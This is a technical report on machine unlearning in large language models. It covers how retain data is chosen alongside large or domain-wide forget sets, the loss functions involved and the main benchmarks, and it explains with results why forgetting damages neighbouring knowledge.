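# Retain data for unlearning large or domain-wide forget sets in language models

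## Forget sets, retain data and the training objective that joins them

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen part of what it learned. There is demand for it in large language models because they memorise pieces of their training text, including private details and copyrighted books, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask for deletion. Some developers also want to remove knowledge that could help an attacker build a weapon. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as making the model lose the content of the targeted data while preserving all other content.

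A company might need to make its language model forget medicine. Afterwards, the model should fail when asked for the dose of a heart drug or the treatment for sepsis, but it should still be able to explain how cells divide, balance a chemical equation and work out which of two trains arrives first. The company trains the model to forget the contents of a collection of medical texts, called the forget set. During the same training, it also uses a second collection, the retain data, to preserve the model's biology, chemistry, ordinary reasoning and everything else. Utility is the model's performance on everything it should keep, and over-forgetting is the loss of knowledge it should have kept.

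### The ideal retain set and its stand-in

On paper the second collection is easy to define. Let $D$ be all the text the model trained on and $D_f$ the part it must forget. The ideal retain set is the remainder:

$$D_r = D \setminus D_f$$

For the company, $D_r$ is the whole training corpus without medicine. A model trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone would never have been exposed to the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats such retraining as, by definition, the best approach in principle.

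Nobody retrains a large model from scratch to remove data, mainly because of the cost. Deletion requests also keep coming. The European regulation gives a developer 30 days to act (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *MUSE*), so two requests a month apart would force two complete retrainings. Commercial developers keep their training data private, and an outsider who downloads a model's weights usually cannot get the corpus. Even the owner would struggle to sort it, because web corpora run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard it is to work out what such a corpus contains. To remove medicine, for example, a company would have to decide whether each news story that mentions a hospital counts as medicine.

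Most methods therefore adjust the trained model with a short round of further training. This avoids retraining from scratch, but $D_r$ is still far too large to train on in full. Maini and colleagues let computation grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, so their methods draw one random retain example for each forget example. *TOFU* later became a common test bed. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) uses it and excludes 400 non-target items from the unlearning run, to mimic real situations in which nobody can go through all the data that should be retained.

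A small sample thus stands in for $D_r$. Papers tend to call both the "retain set" and use the same symbol for them, which hides how drastic the substitution is. A few thousand passages may have to protect what a model learned from trillions of tokens. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an asymmetry between the facts to forget, which are finite though people can ask about them in endless ways, and the facts to keep, which cannot be listed. Retain coverage is how much of the knowledge at risk the sample represents.

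### Two losses and a weight

A loss is a number, computed from the model's behaviour on some data, that training pushes down. Unlearning usually adds two of them together:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda \, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $D_r$, from now on, for the sample. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model loses its knowledge of the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ stays low as long as the model handles the retain data well. At each step, the training program takes a batch of medical text and a batch of retain text, computes both losses, and adjusts the weights to lower the sum. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Methods that use no retain data start from the case $\lambda = 0$, where the retain term vanishes.

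Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, write the weight as $\gamma$, while Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, put a separate weight on each loss. Only the ratio of the two weights determines which model has the lowest total loss, so the difference is just notation.

Three forget losses are common in the literature. In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that follows it, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the current model assigns to $y$ given $x$, and $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the probability the original model assigned. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data.

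The oldest and simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and makes the forget text less and less probable:

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

This loss has no floor. A probability can always shrink further, so the logarithm keeps falling, and the method keeps pushing on examples that the model has already lost. Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization, or NPO, to fix that. It lowers the probability of the forget text relative to the original model and eases off as the text becomes improbable:

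$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Differentiating the formula shows how NPO eases off. If $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_0$, the NPO update for an example equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1, so the two methods take the same step. As $r$ approaches zero, so does the multiplier, and the example stops affecting training. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon this happens. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a tenth of its original probability gets a multiplier of 0.18. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues use, the multiplier is still 0.89, so NPO with a small $\beta$ stays close to gradient ascent for quite a while.

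RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works inside the network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it to remove hazardous knowledge. When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. RMU pushes the activations on forget text, at one chosen layer, towards a fixed random direction:

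$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ denotes the activations at that layer, $u$ is a random unit vector drawn once and held fixed, and $c$ is a scale factor. The full loss also averages over the tokens in each text. Li and colleagues found that large activations in an early layer make it hard for later layers to process the text. They update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

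The retain losses mirror these. The most direct is next-word prediction, which simply continues ordinary training on the retain data:

$$\ell_r = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Another uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It penalises any shift in the probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations of retain text:

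$$\ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

(Maini and colleagues put the two distributions in the opposite order, which changes the numbers somewhat but not the purpose.) RMU comes with a retain loss of its own kind, the squared distance between activations, which keeps the internal state of the model on retain text close to where it was:

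$$\ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

Next-word prediction trains the model to match the retain text, so the model can keep learning from that text. The KL and activation losses train it to match the original model, including its errors. Before the first update, the current and original models are identical, so these two losses and their gradients are zero. The first update therefore comes from the forget loss alone, and these retain losses begin to counteract it only after the weights have changed.

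Researchers combine forget losses and retain losses fairly freely. Gradient ascent paired with next-word prediction is called gradient difference, and Lee and colleagues pair gradient ascent and NPO with each of the two output-based retain losses to get four methods. The retain loss is always an average over the sample. If none of the company's retain passages involves enzymes, the loss doesn't directly measure any decline in what the model knows about them. Any protection for that knowledge has to come from passages that rely on some of the same weights.

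### A list of facts or a whole field

The company might have received a narrower request, say from one patient who wants her record gone. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, give the two cases separate definitions. Instance-level forgetting removes specific statements or passages; their example is the sentence "Ron is 16 years old." Domain-level forgetting removes the knowledge tied to a coherent subject, such as the *Harry Potter* universe or biosecurity. Formally, they assume a function $\phi$ that assigns every passage to a domain, and the "real" forget set for domain $q$ is then

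$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{\, x \in D \;:\; \phi(x) = q \,\}$$

A larger, "ideal" forget set also includes every passage that carries the same information in other words, even if that passage never appeared in the training corpus. When the target is a single statement, the ideal set likewise includes its paraphrases, because a model that forgets one sentence but still answers a paraphrase of it has forgotten little of the information.

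A forget set can include a patient's record and a fair range of paraphrases, but it can only sample a domain as broad as medicine. Xu and colleagues approximate a domain by having the model itself generate text about it until further text adds almost no semantic variety. Both terms of the training objective are computed on samples, and training does not use the function $\phi$, which would define the boundary between medicine and biology.

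Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set defines the effective forget set. Their own targets are narrow topics of 25 facts each, but the argument applies more strongly to a whole field. The company could choose to remove physiology or keep it, for example. If physiology chapters go into the retain data, training acts to preserve that knowledge. If they stay out, whether the model keeps it depends on how far the damage from unlearning the medical texts spreads. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers often curate forget data carefully but select retain data with greater flexibility.

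Researchers do not label these requests consistently. Qiu and colleagues refer to sample-level and entity-level requests, and note that researchers usually handle an entity, such as a person or a book, by collecting samples about it. Maini and colleagues call their benchmark entity-level, while Xu and colleagues classify it as instance-level forgetting. This report groups it with the lists because it supplies a closed list of questions.

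The TOFU benchmark consists of 200 fictitious authors created with GPT-4, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs. Researchers first train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these authors weren't in any model's earlier training data, researchers know exactly what data should remain. That data is also small enough to train on, so they can build the ideal comparison model, which is unavailable in real cases.

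*RWKU* (2024) tests the unlearning of real knowledge that models already hold. Its targets are 200 famous people, and it uses 13,131 questions and prompts to test forgetting and another 11,379 to test neighbouring knowledge.

MUSE uses longer texts, namely BBC news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. The retain set is other articles for the news and fan-written wiki pages about the series for the books. MUSE's six criteria cover verbatim recall, factual knowledge, traces that a text was in the training data, utility, larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

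WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is closest to the company's problem. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. The forget data consists of biology papers from PubMed and documents from GitHub. Li and colleagues keep the test questions out of training because they want methods that remove a whole distribution of knowledge from limited samples. They tried to remove only biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit of removing chemistry knowledge would outweigh the harm to general capabilities.

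### Retain data for training and retain questions for testing

The word "retain" also covers two uses of data that are easy to confuse. The company trains the model on retain data to protect its other knowledge, then tests it on retain questions to check whether this worked. If the questions come from the training passages, the model may score well only because it was trained on those passages, even though it has lost related biology knowledge.

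Papers differ in how strictly they separate retain training data from retain test data. TOFU draws both from the same pool of authors, but adds two tests outside that pool, one on real authors and one on world facts. It takes three measures on each of the three tests and combines all nine scores in a harmonic mean, so a single near-zero score greatly lowers the overall result. Peleg and colleagues enforce a strict separation in SUITE, their dataset of four forget topics. They sort related retain questions into 16 tiers by closeness to the topic, train on half of the questions in the 11 nearest tiers, and test on the other half plus all of the 5 most distant tiers. The test therefore covers both new questions on familiar subjects and subjects absent from the retain training data.

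Work on WMDP uses different sources for retain training and for measuring utility. Li and colleagues collected retain corpora from biology and computing but trained on Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles, and Dang and colleagues kept that choice in a preprint of November 2026. Both groups measure utility with MMLU, the multiple-choice test from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which covers 57 tasks across the humanities, the social sciences, the hard sciences and other areas. This breadth makes MMLU suitable for checking that everything else survives, but the average can hide damage to a single subject. Suppose the company's model dropped in college biology from 75% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, and its other scores stayed the same. If all 57 tasks count equally, its MMLU average would drop by less than one percentage point.

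## Why forgetting damages other knowledge, and what a larger forget set changes

Training a model to forget medicine can also lower its biology score, because the updates that make medical text less probable change some weights the model also uses for biology. For one small update, a short calculation predicts the size of this side effect and how much of it a given piece of retain data can repair.

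### One update and three losses

Let $L_D(\theta)$ be the model's next-word prediction loss on some data $D$. The gradient $g_D$ is a list with one number for each weight, the rate at which $L_D$ rises as that weight increases. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set by moving the weights a small distance along the forget gradient, from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_f$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the loss is close to a straight slope over that distance (a first-order Taylor expansion), the change on any other data is

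$$L_D(\theta + \eta g_f) - L_D(\theta) \;\approx\; \eta \,\langle g_f, g_D \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. If it is positive, the forget step also makes the model worse on $D$, while a value near zero means the step has little effect on the model's performance there. For NPO or RMU, that method's own update replaces $\eta g_f$.

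*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) used this inner product to compare unlearning methods, assuming the weights stay close to their starting values. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recomputes it at every step of a run. The paper uses it as a guide to which data the model will get worse on and in what order, because it can't predict the outcome of a whole run.

Suppose a model with only three weights is being trained to forget a passage on treating sepsis. A related passage explains how white blood cells kill bacteria, and an unrelated one describes a river. The gradients are (5, 0, 0) for the sepsis passage, (4, 3, 0) for the related passage and (0, 3, 4) for the river passage, and the step size is 0.01. The forget step adds 0.05 to the first weight and doesn't change the other two. This raises the loss by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 on the sepsis passage and by 0.05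 × 4 = 0.20 on the related passage. The loss on the river passage stays the same because it doesn't depend on the first weight.

A retain step lowers the loss on some retain text by moving the weights against the gradient of that loss. If the company uses the neighbour as retain data, the step changes the weights by (−0.04, −0.03, 0). If it uses the river passage, the step changes them by (0, −0.03, −0.04). The total changes in loss are as follows.

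| Updates | Sepsis (forget) | White blood cells (neighbour) | River (distant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget step only | +0.25 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Forget step and retain step on the neighbour | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Forget step and retain step on the river | +0.25 | +0.11 | −0.25 |

Nearby retain data protects neighbouring knowledge but undoes four-fifths of the forgetting, whereas distant retain data leaves the forgetting intact and repairs a little under half of the damage.

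The retain weight $\lambda$ shifts this balance. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a retain step on the neighbour returns its loss to the starting value, and 0.09 of the forgetting remains. A retain step on the river passage needs a $\lambda$ of about 2.2 to restore the neighbour's loss, but the full 0.25 of forgetting remains. Distant text looks better here only because the river passage and the neighbour happen to share the second weight. If the river passage's gradient were (0, 0, 5), no value of $\lambda$ would help the neighbour.

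All these figures hold the gradients fixed at their starting values, but in a real run every update changes them. As the model memorizes the river passage, the gradient on that passage shrinks, and so does the protection it gives. The figures also assume that the retain loss is next-word prediction, because a KL or activation loss has no gradient before the first update.

The conflict in the example lies entirely in the first weight. Raising it makes the model forget sepsis but damages the neighbour, and lowering it reverses both effects. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a general version of this. It splits an update to a weight matrix into separate directions and shows that when the forget and retain gradients conflict along a direction, any sufficiently small step along it that helps one objective must harm the other. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that the inner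 product of the two gradients determines the minimum loss of retain utility for a given amount of forgetting.

### More training and more to forget

Adding examples to the forget set changes the direction of the total update as well as its length. Suppose each example's gradient has a part of length 3 that all the examples share and a part of length 4 that is unique to it, with each unique part at right angles to the shared part and to the other unique parts. In one step, the unique part is larger. After 100 steps on 100 different examples, again with fixed gradients, the shared parts add up to 300 but the unique parts add up to only 40, because lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras's theorem (4 × √100). The total update then points almost entirely along what the examples have in common. In a collection of medical papers, that could include physiology, technical vocabulary and the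 sentence patterns of research writing, all of which harmless biology papers also use.

Real gradients are messier, but Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models*, report measurements that fit this picture. They trained separate adapters (small sets of added weights that each store one change to the model) to forget different batches of text. Adapters for batches from the same source pointed in similar directions, while adapters for unrelated domains were almost at right angles. An adapter trained to retain some TOFU authors pointed partly against those trained to forget others.

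They then added together three adapters, each trained on a third of WMDP's cybersecurity texts, which cut the model's MMLU score from 58.19% to 23.90%, about what guessing would give. Applied separately, each adapter left the score at 52% or higher. When the researchers instead combined one adapter for each of three unrelated subjects (cybersecurity, biosecurity and a *Harry Potter* book), MMLU fell by only about one point, to 57.25%. The collapse within a single subject shows the danger of adding similar updates at full strength. A single training run on the pooled texts, with a suitable step size, would not necessarily cause the same collapse.

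Zhong and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on TOFU with different training lengths and forget set sizes. In the table, the MMLU column gives accuracy and the other columns give word overlap with the reference answers, all in percent.

| Run | Forget set | Other fictional authors (retain) | Real authors | World facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 91.54 | 89.93 | 71.20 | 81.94 | 58.89 |
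| After 5 epochs | 55.10 | 66.08 | 58.35 | 79.94 | 54.44 |
| Forgetting 5% of the data | 69.95 | 82.06 | 69.42 | 80.80 | 57.16 |
| Forgetting 25% of the data | 71.23 | 72.34 | 72.25 | 84.62 | 55.97 |

Over five epochs (passes through the forget set), scores fell more for knowledge closer to the target. The retain score fell by 24 points, real authors by almost 13, and world facts by 2. The paper describes real authors as relatively stable, but the drop in that score would follow from the inner product if questions about real writers share some weights with questions about invented ones.

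The comparison of sizes is more useful for domain-wide unlearning, because both runs ended with nearly the same amount of forgetting. With the larger forget set, the retain score was almost 10 points lower and MMLU about 1 point lower. Zhong and colleagues conclude that larger sets also weaken unrelated knowledge, yet their scores for real authors and world facts were higher with the larger set. The extra damage was mainly to knowledge closest to the forget set. However, two sizes on one benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule.

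*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, by Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, reports a similar trend on TOFU. They removed 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors and found that every standard method balanced forgetting and utility less well as the share grew. Their own method kept over 85% utility at the two smaller sizes and 70% at the largest. They also report a steep drop in forget quality, TOFU's measure of how closely the model resembles one retrained without the forget set. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test, and the same difference between two models gives a lower p-value when the test uses more questions.

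Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, studied facts linked to the target in a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things joined by relations. Utility fell further when they increased the number of facts to forget from 50 to 100, though they show this only in a plot. In their main experiments, the damage could be uneven. After gradient ascent on facts phrased as questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same answer as before to only 26% of questions about neighbouring facts, while its MMLU score stayed at 63.3%.

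The model may not have lost three-quarters of the neighbouring knowledge. The training and the test both used questions with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", so the model may have just learned to avoid "Yes". When the researchers wrote the same facts as plain sentences, 95% of the neighbouring answers stayed the same, but the model also forgot far less of what it was meant to forget.

### Results with long texts

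In 2024, *MUSE* made scalability a formal test by tracking a model's scores as the forget set grows. Its news forget set has 0.8 million tokens, over five times the size of TOFU's. In its experiments, two of the methods best at removing memorised text, NPO and task vectors, struggled with large forget sets. (The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights.)

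Later experiments on MUSE show that the damage to other knowledge depends heavily on the retain loss. Zhou and colleagues report that gradient ascent and NPO, with no retain data, both reduced the score on the news retain questions from 54.63 to zero. With next-word prediction on retain data added, NPO scored 42.37, but gradient ascent scored only 5.85. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang instead paired NPO with a KL retain loss in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026). On the *Harry Potter* books, this roughly halved the model's knowledge of the forget set while lowering the retain score only from 69.13 to 67.74. Unlearning a forget set of a million tokens or more therefore need not severely damage a model's other knowledge.

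The conditions for that result were favourable because the retain questions cover the same fan-written wiki pages that serve as retain data. On news, where the forget and retain articles come from the same pool, the same method removed less than a quarter of the forget knowledge and still lowered the retain score by about ten points. Greater overlap between the gradients would explain the difference, although the two experiments also used different base models.

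Doubling the forget set sometimes does little harm to general skills. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 songs and 50 books. The goal is to stop a model from reciting chosen works while it keeps everything else, including its ability to recite other works. The paper compares requests to forget 50 and 100 works, using the works' own text as forget data. It tests three methods: RMU; SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference; and UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate its own earlier predictions with the unwanted token's probability lowered. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, on six tests of skills such as arithmetic, reasoning and coding.

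| Model and method | 50 works | 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UNDIAL | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimNPO | −10.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | −15.6 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimNPO | −3.9 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | −0.7 | −2.4 |

UNDIAL hardly changed, while RMU became much worse on Llama. SimNPO did better with a larger forget set, which is hard to explain as an effect of size. This result suggests that these averages vary a good deal with the particular works or run, so small differences mean little.

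The skill tests also miss most of the forgetting that spreads beyond the target. With a forget set of 50 works, UNDIAL and SimNPO had already removed between 83% and 100% of the passages that these two models could recite from works outside that set, so a larger request could do little further damage to this recall. The loss shows that the update reached well beyond its target, though few developers would mind if a model stopped reciting other song lyrics.

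### Larger models

Di Gennaro and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on TOFU, then unlearned 10% of its authors. Before unlearning, the larger models had memorised more. According to the researchers' fitted curves, each doubling in size raised the score for exact recall by about 20% and the score on reworded questions by about 8%. After unlearning, forgetting was similar at every size, but retain utility was higher in the larger models. This held for both SimNPO and the researchers' own method, which stops training once the forget text no longer dominates the plausible alternatives. The larger models may well have started with higher utility, so their higher final scores don't by themselves show that they lost less.

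In the CleanSlate experiments, Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters each lost 0.9 points on the skill tests after unlearning with SimNPO, even though the larger model had over eight times as many forget examples. But the larger model lost 97% of the passages it could recite from other works, while the smaller one lost 72%.

### Forget sets that reach too far

Developers have a reason to use large forget sets. Kim and colleagues taught a model ten facts about each of 20 fictional authors, then ran gradient ascent on five of the ten. The average probability of the targeted answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312. The other five answers about the same authors fell only to 0.624, close to the 0.658 for unrelated authors. Forgetting had barely spread from the targeted facts to the rest of what the model knew about each person. A company that wants to remove medical knowledge therefore can't count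 on a few hundred passages to remove the whole field, and it may be tempted to add all the medical text it can find to the forget set.

Some of that text will be new to the model. To test the effect, Kim and colleagues added five more facts about each author that the model had never learned. The targeted answers ended at almost the same probability as without these facts, 0.292, but the probability of answers about unrelated authors fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658. The model's written answers about unrelated authors suffered less. Their word overlap with the correct answers was 0.609, compared with 0.640 without the extra facts.

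The first-order formula shows where the damage comes from. The forget gradient is an average, so it splits into a learned part $g_L$ and a never-learned part $g_N$. If $p$ is the share of never-learned text in the forget set, the change in the retain loss is

$$\Delta L_r \;\approx\; \eta\,(1-p)\,\langle g_L, g_r \rangle \;+\; \eta\, p\,\langle g_N, g_r \rangle$$

Kim and colleagues measured both inner products and found that the one for never-learned text was far larger. They argue that the model has stored no fact from this text for unlearning to target, so the text's gradient overlaps broadly with whatever else the model uses to answer questions.

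Gradient ascent adds to the problem by pushing hardest on text to which the model already assigns low probability. When a model assigns probability $q$ to the correct next token, the loss changes with that token's raw score at a rate of $1-q$. The rate is 0.01 for a token predicted with 99% confidence and 0.9 for one given a 10% chance. NPO does the same at the start, because its first step is identical to gradient ascent's.

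Kim and colleagues also compared three automatic ways to build a forget set when the original training data is unavailable. One asks a language model to recall facts freely, another follows the procedure from RWKU, and their own method checks whether the target model gives each fact consistently. In the resulting sets, 91%, 68% and 54% of the facts were outside the original forget data, and retain loss rose by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively. The sets differ in other ways too, so these three results can't establish exactly how retain loss depends on the share of outside facts. Even their own method produced a set made up mostly of outside facts, and a forget set for a whole field, gathered from outside sources, could easily have the same problem.

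A forget set can also cover too much of a single sentence. In the answer "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", only the place is private, but most methods suppress the whole sentence, including ordinary words such as "was born in". Zhou and colleagues found that NPO reduced utility on TOFU by about 86%, from 0.76 to 0.11. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74%. Loss on the ordinary words rose even though they were no longer targets, so narrowing the forget text solved only a small part of the problem.

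Jha and colleagues tested the widest kind of selection, in which a search engine finds the forget data. Popular works leave traces in unlikely documents, including a Python file, a newspaper report and a restaurant review that all contained lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up". The researchers searched for such traces by keyword in a large pretraining corpus, and by keyword and exact match in a smaller corpus that includes code, instructions and worked reasoning. They cut the results into short passages and used these as forget data instead of the works themselves. The table gives averages over three models for a request to remove about 50 works. "Removed" is the share of recitable passages from the requested works that the model could no longer recite, and "skills" is the average change on the six tests in percentage points.

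| Source of the forget data | RMU: removed | RMU: skills | UNDIAL: removed | UNDIAL: skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The works themselves | 67.5% | −5.9 | 100.0% | +0.1 |
| Keyword search, pretraining corpus | 32.8% | −12.7 | 98.2% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search, smaller corpus | 37.4% | −20.5 | 92.9% | −5.3 |
| Exact match, smaller corpus | 34.8% | −17.6 | 84.5% | −2.0 |

With both methods, unlearning on the search results removed less of the target and harmed general skills more than unlearning on the works themselves, even though it used fewer examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the keyword search of the pretraining corpus produced 2,901 passages, compared with 8,513 from the works. RMU lowered scores across the skill tests by 38.5 points with the smaller set and 15.6 points with the larger one. With the smaller set, a score of about 65% on a reasoning test fell to zero. The content of the forget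 set mattered more than its size here. The harm was worst with the corpus that includes code and worked reasoning, perhaps because some of the retrieved passages had helped the model learn the skills being tested.

SimNPO is the exception, because it removed only about 7% to 11% of the recitable passages and left skills almost unchanged when trained on the search results, but removed all of the passages and lowered skills by 5.1 points when trained on the works themselves. A wide selection is therefore most dangerous when the method is strong enough to remove what was selected. Every run used the same 1,646 Wikitext passages as retain data, whether the forget set held only song lyrics and book extracts or also included fragments of code, journalism and worked reasoning.

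## General text or harmless text from the same domain

A company that wants its model to forget medicine can take its retain data from general text, such as Wikipedia articles on every subject, or from harmless text in the same domain, such as biology papers unrelated to treating patients. In the three-weight example, nearby text protected neighbouring knowledge but undid most of the forgetting, while distant text left the forgetting intact but protected less. Real models show the same tradeoff, but they may also learn to tell the forget data from the retain data by writing style, regardless of subject.

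### Why WMDP used Wikipedia

Li and colleagues built same-domain corpora for WMDP in 2024. For biology, the forget set is the PubMed papers behind the benchmark's questions. The retain corpus is a sample of papers from general biology. The researchers excluded every paper in the forget set and used keywords to filter out others on the benchmark's hazardous topics.

For cybersecurity, the researchers searched GitHub. The forget search used terms such as "firewall bypass" and "network sniffing". A language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive technique, and they kept only those scoring 9 or more. The retain search used six terms from ordinary computing: data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming.

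Li and colleagues built these retain corpora but trained on Wikitext instead. They found that their method worked better when the retain text clearly differed in content from the forget text, because otherwise the model relearned what it was supposed to forget. They give no scores for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. They released the unused corpora, hoping that later methods could make better use of them.

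The model could relearn the target knowledge if a retain passage contains some of it. Keyword exclusion catches a biology paper that names a hazardous topic but misses one that describes the same technique in other words. If the retain loss is next-word prediction, the model then trains directly on the knowledge it should be losing.

Relearning can also happen without any such leak. Training on WMDP has to move the activations on forget text while holding those on retain text in place. Suppose one step in the network multiplies its input $z$ by a weight matrix, and training changes that matrix by $\Delta W$. The output then moves by $\Delta W z_f$ on a forget passage and by $\Delta W z_r$ on a retain passage, and the two movements can differ only so much:

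$$\lVert \Delta W z_f - \Delta W z_r \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \Delta W \rVert \, \lVert z_f - z_r \rVert$$

If a passage about a dangerous virus and one about a harmless virus produce nearly the same input to the weights being changed, a modest change to those weights shifts both outputs by nearly the same amount. Keeping the output for the harmless passage fixed therefore also keeps the output for the dangerous one nearly fixed. An article about a football club produces a very different input, so the same change can shift the outputs for the virus passages without affecting the output for the article.

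One experiment in the first version of the WMDP paper might have tested the relearning explanation. The researchers removed cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral-7B and then trained it further on text about computing, after which its score on the hazardous questions recovered. This would be strong evidence for their concern if harmless text alone caused the recovery. However, the paper's main description lists the retain corpus as the source of that text, while the caption beside the results lists the forget set.

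### What Wikitext protected

The first version of the paper used an unlearning method called CUT, which the final version replaced with RMU. Both have the same retain loss, but RMU uses a random direction, while CUT compares the activations for two prompts, one telling the model that it is a novice at some topic and the other that it is an expert, and pushes the activations from expert towards novice.

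The first version reports CUT's results by subject for two open models. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
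| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell by 1.5 points, but its virology score fell to chance. If all 57 subjects count equally, virology and computer security account for about half of the overall fall, and the other 55 subjects lost less than a point each on average. College biology was almost unchanged. Wikitext therefore protected most of the model's knowledge, including much of its biology, but not knowledge close to the unlearning target.

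The damage extended further in Yi-34B. Scores fell by 38 points in computer security and by 15 in college computer science, a broader subject. This doesn't show that unlearning harms larger models more, because the researchers tuned the retain-loss weight separately for each model, using 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B.

Li and colleagues count the losses in virology and computer security as over-forgetting, since the MMLU questions in these subjects cover introductory material that they wanted to keep. They link the losses to the use of Wikitext as retain data, because it can't help the method distinguish hazardous from harmless knowledge within virology, and they encourage others to try the subject corpora as retain data. The final version of their paper reports that RMU also lowers accuracy in both subjects.

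The final version also reports RMU results on three ordinary academic subjects. The researchers used textbook passages as forget data, then tested the model on the subject it should forget and on a related one it should keep. They describe no new retain text for these runs, so they presumably used Wikitext again. The table gives percent accuracy before and after unlearning.

| Subject to forget | Its accuracy | Related subject to keep | Its accuracy | All of MMLU |
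|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |

Jurisprudence lost the most, about three-quarters of its margin over guessing. Mathematics fell 5.4 points from a starting score less than 10 points above guessing, so it lost over half of its margin. Econometrics lost about a fifth. The pattern also depends on the unlearning method. In the first version, CUT lowered mathematics by only about one point but reduced jurisprudence to 32.4%.

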